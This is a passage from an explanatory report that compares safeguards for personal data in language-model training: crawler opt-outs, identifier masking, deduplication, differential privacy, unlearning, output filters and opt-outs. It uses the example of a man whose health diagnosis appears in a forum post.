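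These page fetchers do not collect training text, and some companies treat them differently from training crawlers. PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified page fetchers reached barred pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT's fetcher did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply when a user has requested the page. TollBit's figures therefore do not prove that the large companies' training crawlers have stopped obeying robots.txt. But Liu and colleagues point out that a fetched page could still enter training data if the company trains on its users' conversations.

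Text can also reach a developer through an archive. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, reports 5,880 cases where a site's rules for AI companies' own crawlers conflict with its rules for Common Crawl's. A site that blocks OpenAI's crawler but admits Common Crawl's still lets its pages into an archive that OpenAI has used. FineWeb, a widely used collection drawn from that archive, includes text from sites that expressly bar AI training.

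Cui and colleagues also tested models on 2,622 sentences from restricted sites. Commercial models had memorised 382 of them and open models 93. Some of the sites were American local news outlets, which often name private people in reports of crimes and accidents. The effect on a person named in an article is the same whether or not a crawler broke a rule, and the test does not prove that any did. The models may have learned the sentences from copies on other sites, or before the outlets changed their rules.

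### Who decides what a website signals

Few websites opt out of AI training, and when they do, a software company has often made the choice for them. Lawenda examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% and 3.82% opted out. The Czech rate was the highest, and 78% of the Czech opt-outs came from one web-shop platform, Shoptet. Around August 2026, Shoptet had begun adding a line barring AI training to its customers' robots.txt files unless they changed the setting.

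Between 60% and 95% of a platform's sites had the settings when the platform switched them on for its customers, compared with at most 2.1% when customers had to switch them on themselves. The high Czech figure therefore mostly reflects protection for web shops, which publish far less about private lives than forums do.

A company that hosts forums could set the same default. Berg's diagnosis might then stay out of future training data because of a decision by a company he had never heard of, which could reverse it without telling him. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has blocked training crawlers by default for new customers since 15 September 2026, according to PPC Land. It blocks them in its own network, so the block does not depend on the crawler's cooperation. But the default covers only pages that display advertisements, and a choir's forum may not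 have any.

Someone who objects to training on a page that names them has to persuade the site's owner to act, and an owner who wants the site to appear in chatbots' answers has a reason to refuse.

### Masking names and other identifiers

The most important score for software that masks personal details before training is recall, the share of those details it finds. Software with 97% recall would miss 30 million identifying mentions in a collection that contained a billion.

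Independent tests have found much lower recall. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested OpenAI's downloadable masking model without tuning it to each kind of text. The last column of the table applies the results to a billion mentions.

| Type of text | Recall | Left per billion mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text with many kinds of personal details | 84.9% | 151 million |
| Customer support messages in English | 84.1% | 159 million |
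| Medical questions | 81.8% | 182 million |
| A second synthetic collection | 70.4% | 296 million |
| Financial documents in English | 49.0% | 510 million |

Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so in some of these misses the filter would still have hidden most of a name. The 98–99% that OpenAI reported to the Canadian regulators came from a tool tuned on part of the benchmark.

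The errors also vary by type of detail and by language. On a combined score for finding details and avoiding false alarms, Uppala measured 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for personal names. On encyclopaedic text, the score for names was 0.40 in English but about 0.03 in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi. The low scores are partly due to the many public figures in such text, whom OpenAI's filter is supposed to leave alone, but this does not explain the gap between languages.

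In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn that the filter can miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional customs. Models may also memorise rare words more readily, so unusual names may be more likely both to get past the filter and to be memorised.

A filter set to catch more personal information also removes more ordinary text. *Surprise Masking* (2026) tests a method that uses another model's probability estimates to choose which tokens to mask. In a pretraining experiment with a small model, raising recall from 77% to 98% meant masking 60% more tokens. Context makes the choice harder, because the same name may need masking in one sentence and not in another. *ReCoPII* (2026) reports that language models told to extract identifiers directly failed to fully mask 43–64% of the mentions they should have masked, and masked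 more than half of those they should have kept.

Even if masking worked perfectly, Berg's neighbours could still recognise him from the context it leaves. OpenAI's filter looks for eight kinds of detail, such as names, addresses and account numbers, but not health information. De Bourcy and colleagues explain that the filter often preserves context that is not strongly linked to a person.

Anyone can test a published filter. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer ran it on all its training text, or with which settings.

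### Fake names, synthetic text and duplicates

A developer can replace each identifier with a fake one instead of a blank, which keeps the text natural. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) uses a language model to do this in a set of conversations and measures how many of the original details survive. The measure covers only details that someone has already annotated, so it misses sentences that identify a person by describing them. A fake name may also belong to a real person. If the software changed Tomas Berg to Erik Lund in a text about Berg's multiple sclerosis, it would protect Berg but could teach a model trained on the text that a real Erik Lund has the disease. Choosing a different fake name for each copy of a text would reduce this risk, because the model would not repeatedly see the same name linked to the illness.

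Synthetic text generated from scratch is not meant to describe real people, but the model that writes it has usually learned from web text and may reproduce what it has memorised, so a developer still has to check the output for real people. Synthetic text also does little to protect people in a web crawl if the developer uses it in addition to the crawl.

Removing duplicates mainly protects people whose details appear on many pages, because repetition makes a text easier to memorise and to detect. It does little for Berg, whose diagnosis appears once, and models can memorise unusual passages even without duplicates. Software that looks for matching text can miss a hundred articles that report the same fact in different words. Developers also often repeat good text deliberately. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that its training mixture could include a single document up to seven times,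 because Google drew more heavily on better sources. Outsiders can check for duplicates only if the developer publishes its training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training text can affect the finished model. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. At each training step, the software calculated how each sequence of 1,024 tokens would change the parameters and shrank any change above a fixed size. It then combined the changes from about 518,000 sequences and added random noise. After 100,000 steps, Google calculated the total effect that one sequence could have had.

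Formally, a training procedure M is differentially private with budget ε and failure probability δ if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one sequence, and for any set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including a sequence in the training data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as it would have been without that sequence, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives better protection. VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion.

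If an observer thinks the choir post is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, what they learn from the model can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most about 7.4:1 (e²), or a probability of about 88%, ignoring δ. An observer who starts with a suspicion of one in a thousand can reach at most about 0.7%. These limits hold against every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet, which testing against known attacks cannot establish.

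The guarantee applies to each sequence, not to each person. If the post appears in two sequences, its privacy budget doubles to 4 and the ceiling rises to 98%. With three sequences the ceiling is 99.8%, and for someone whose details appear on hundreds of pages, the formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection. Google counts repeated sequences separately, so its practice of repeating documents weakens their protection. Removing duplicates therefore makes differential privacy more useful.

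Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. Google detected none, although it had found some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

The cost in quality is large, as Google's comparison with two models trained without this protection shows. The scores are percentages.

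| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 partly because of privacy and partly because Google trained it with the older data and methods of Gemma 2. Its low score on general knowledge probably comes from private training itself, since a model that can learn little from any one passage will struggle with facts that few passages mention. This makes it hard to train a model that knows obscure facts about the world without also learning facts about obscure people.

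Some organisations add differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model on their own records. This would protect patients in a hospital's files, but Google warns that it leaves everyone in the original pretraining data unprotected. It also reduces accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests whether a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama can tell if one sentence follows from another. The model's accuracy was 79.5% without differential privacy, 46.2% with a privacy budget of 3 and only 48.3% with a looser budget of 8. Guessing would score about 33%.

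Outsiders can check the mathematics behind a privacy budget and try to extract text from a model whose parameters are public. But without the training data and records, they have to trust that the developer trained the model as described.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never processed certain data, while keeping its other abilities. It could give Berg something close to erasure without the expense of retraining. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Other methods combine this with training on text the model should keep.

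Many evaluations test unlearning by asking about the person by name. *ShadowBench* (2026) also tests whether the model has kept associations linked to the person. It applied three unlearning methods to Qwen3-8B. The strongest reduced the overlap between the model's direct answers and the unwanted text from 0.31 to 0.11, while the other two barely reduced it. With all three methods, the model kept 90–94% of its original score on one measure of the linked associations and 58–69% on another. After such treatment, a model might decline to name Berg's illness but still answer when asked which singer left the choir because of multiple sclerosis.

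The methods made Meta's Llama 3 8B forget more, but they badly damaged it. Its score on a test of other abilities fell from 100 to between 37 and 52. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 5 to between 27 and 82.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used a simple method to recover "forgotten" data from the values a model computes while processing text. Models that retained more of this data tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct it. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that developers should also test whether the information comes back in other languages or scripts. For example, a question in Swedish might bring out a fact that the model no longer gives in English.

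This evidence supports the EDPB's view that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Better methods remain possible, and unlearning may already make an ordinary user less likely to come across a personal detail. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that earlier studies used different models, data and measures, so a developer cannot just pick the method with the best published score. Unlearning also covers only the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds too little evidence that information stays gone when a system also has stored memories, searches documents or receives later updates. If the next update includes a new crawl, the model may learn the choir post again.

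### Filtering answers and restricting access

An output filter checks a chatbot's answer before the user receives it. It can block personal details that the model has memorised, invented or found on the web. Filters that look for exact copies miss leaks that are slightly reworded. A filter that recognises sensitive statements about private people would work better, but it would have to tell private people from public ones and would make some of the same mistakes as masking software.

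Berg could ask the company to block answers about his health. The company would then have to keep his name and his request for as long as it ran the chatbot, and a crude block on "Tomas Berg" would also affect everyone else with that name. Such a filter is easier to check than most safeguards because users can test it by asking questions, though they cannot try every question. It also offers little protection once anyone can download the model.

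Restricting access to a model limits who can try to extract training data from it. Hayes and colleagues found that an extraction can take a very large number of attempts, which a company that monitors the use of its chatbot could notice. Nobody would notice them if the model were running on a private computer. NHS England went further with Foresight by keeping the model inside the same closed platform as the patient records. That suits a research tool with a few approved users but not a public chatbot. Employees and approved users still have access, and the public has to trust the operator's records of what they do.

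### Notices, opt-outs and deletion requests

People can opt out only if they hear about the training. Meta wrote to its users, and in a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by noyb and published in August 2025, almost 75% had heard of the company's plans. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, which suggests that not objecting is a poor sign of approval. The survey does not establish how many wanted to object, because noyb campaigns against Meta's training and some of the other 93% may not have minded.

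People without an account are less likely to hear about training and have fewer options if they do. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, pointed out that Meta's objection form does not seem to cover them, including children in photographs on someone else's account. In June 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority (2024) warned that Meta also bought data from other companies for training, and that people in those data could act only afterwards.

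Defaults strongly affect how many people use an opt-out. Another article by PPC Land reports a study in which eight of ten apps opted users in automatically, and objecting on Facebook or Instagram took eight separate actions. Training was also on by default in ChatGPT, where very few Canadian users had opted out. Even professionals with a direct interest often don't know how to opt out. In a survey of 203 professional artists by Liu and colleagues, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once the researchers explained it, though most did not trust AI companies to obey it.

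These results make it hard to defend an opt-out as a substitute for consent. An opt-out works best for well-informed people who write under their own accounts, and worst for people like Berg, who may need the protection most. An opt-in would leave out people's posts unless they agreed to their use, but it would still not help those who appear only in other people's posts.

Deletion requests have similar limits. A developer that deletes the choir post at Berg's request will collect it again in the next crawl unless it also excludes the page or keeps a digital fingerprint of the text to recognise new copies. If the developer has already finished training, the request helps Berg only with later models. The waiting period the EDPB suggests before training would help only people who know that a particular developer has their data.

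### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Harm it mainly reduces | Main gap | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding websites | Collection of sensitive text | Private details on ordinary sites | Which sites it left out, unless it publishes a list |
| Obeying robots.txt | Collection from sites that object | Sites that do not object, and copies in archives | Whether it obtained the text elsewhere; site owners can check visits by crawlers that identify themselves |
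| Masking or replacing identifiers | Answers that link a name to a private fact | Uncommon names, some languages and identifying context | Whether it ran the filter on all the text, and with what errors |
| Synthetic text | Use of real people's text | Details that the generating model has memorised | How much real text it also used |
| Removing duplicates | Memorisation of widely copied text | Unusual passages and reworded facts | Nearly everything, unless the training data are public |
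| Differential privacy | Extraction, and detection that a text was in the data | Details repeated across many sequences | Whether training followed the stated procedure |
| Unlearning | Direct answers about a person | Indirect questions, other languages and later updates | Results for closed models, which outsiders can test only through questions |
| Output filter | Disclosure to ordinary users | Reworded answers and downloaded models | The filter's error rate across all questions |
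| Restricted access | Extraction by outsiders | Misuse by insiders | Who used the model, and for what |
| Opt-out or deletion request | Use of a person's text in later training | People who never hear of it, and posts by others | Whether it removed every copy |
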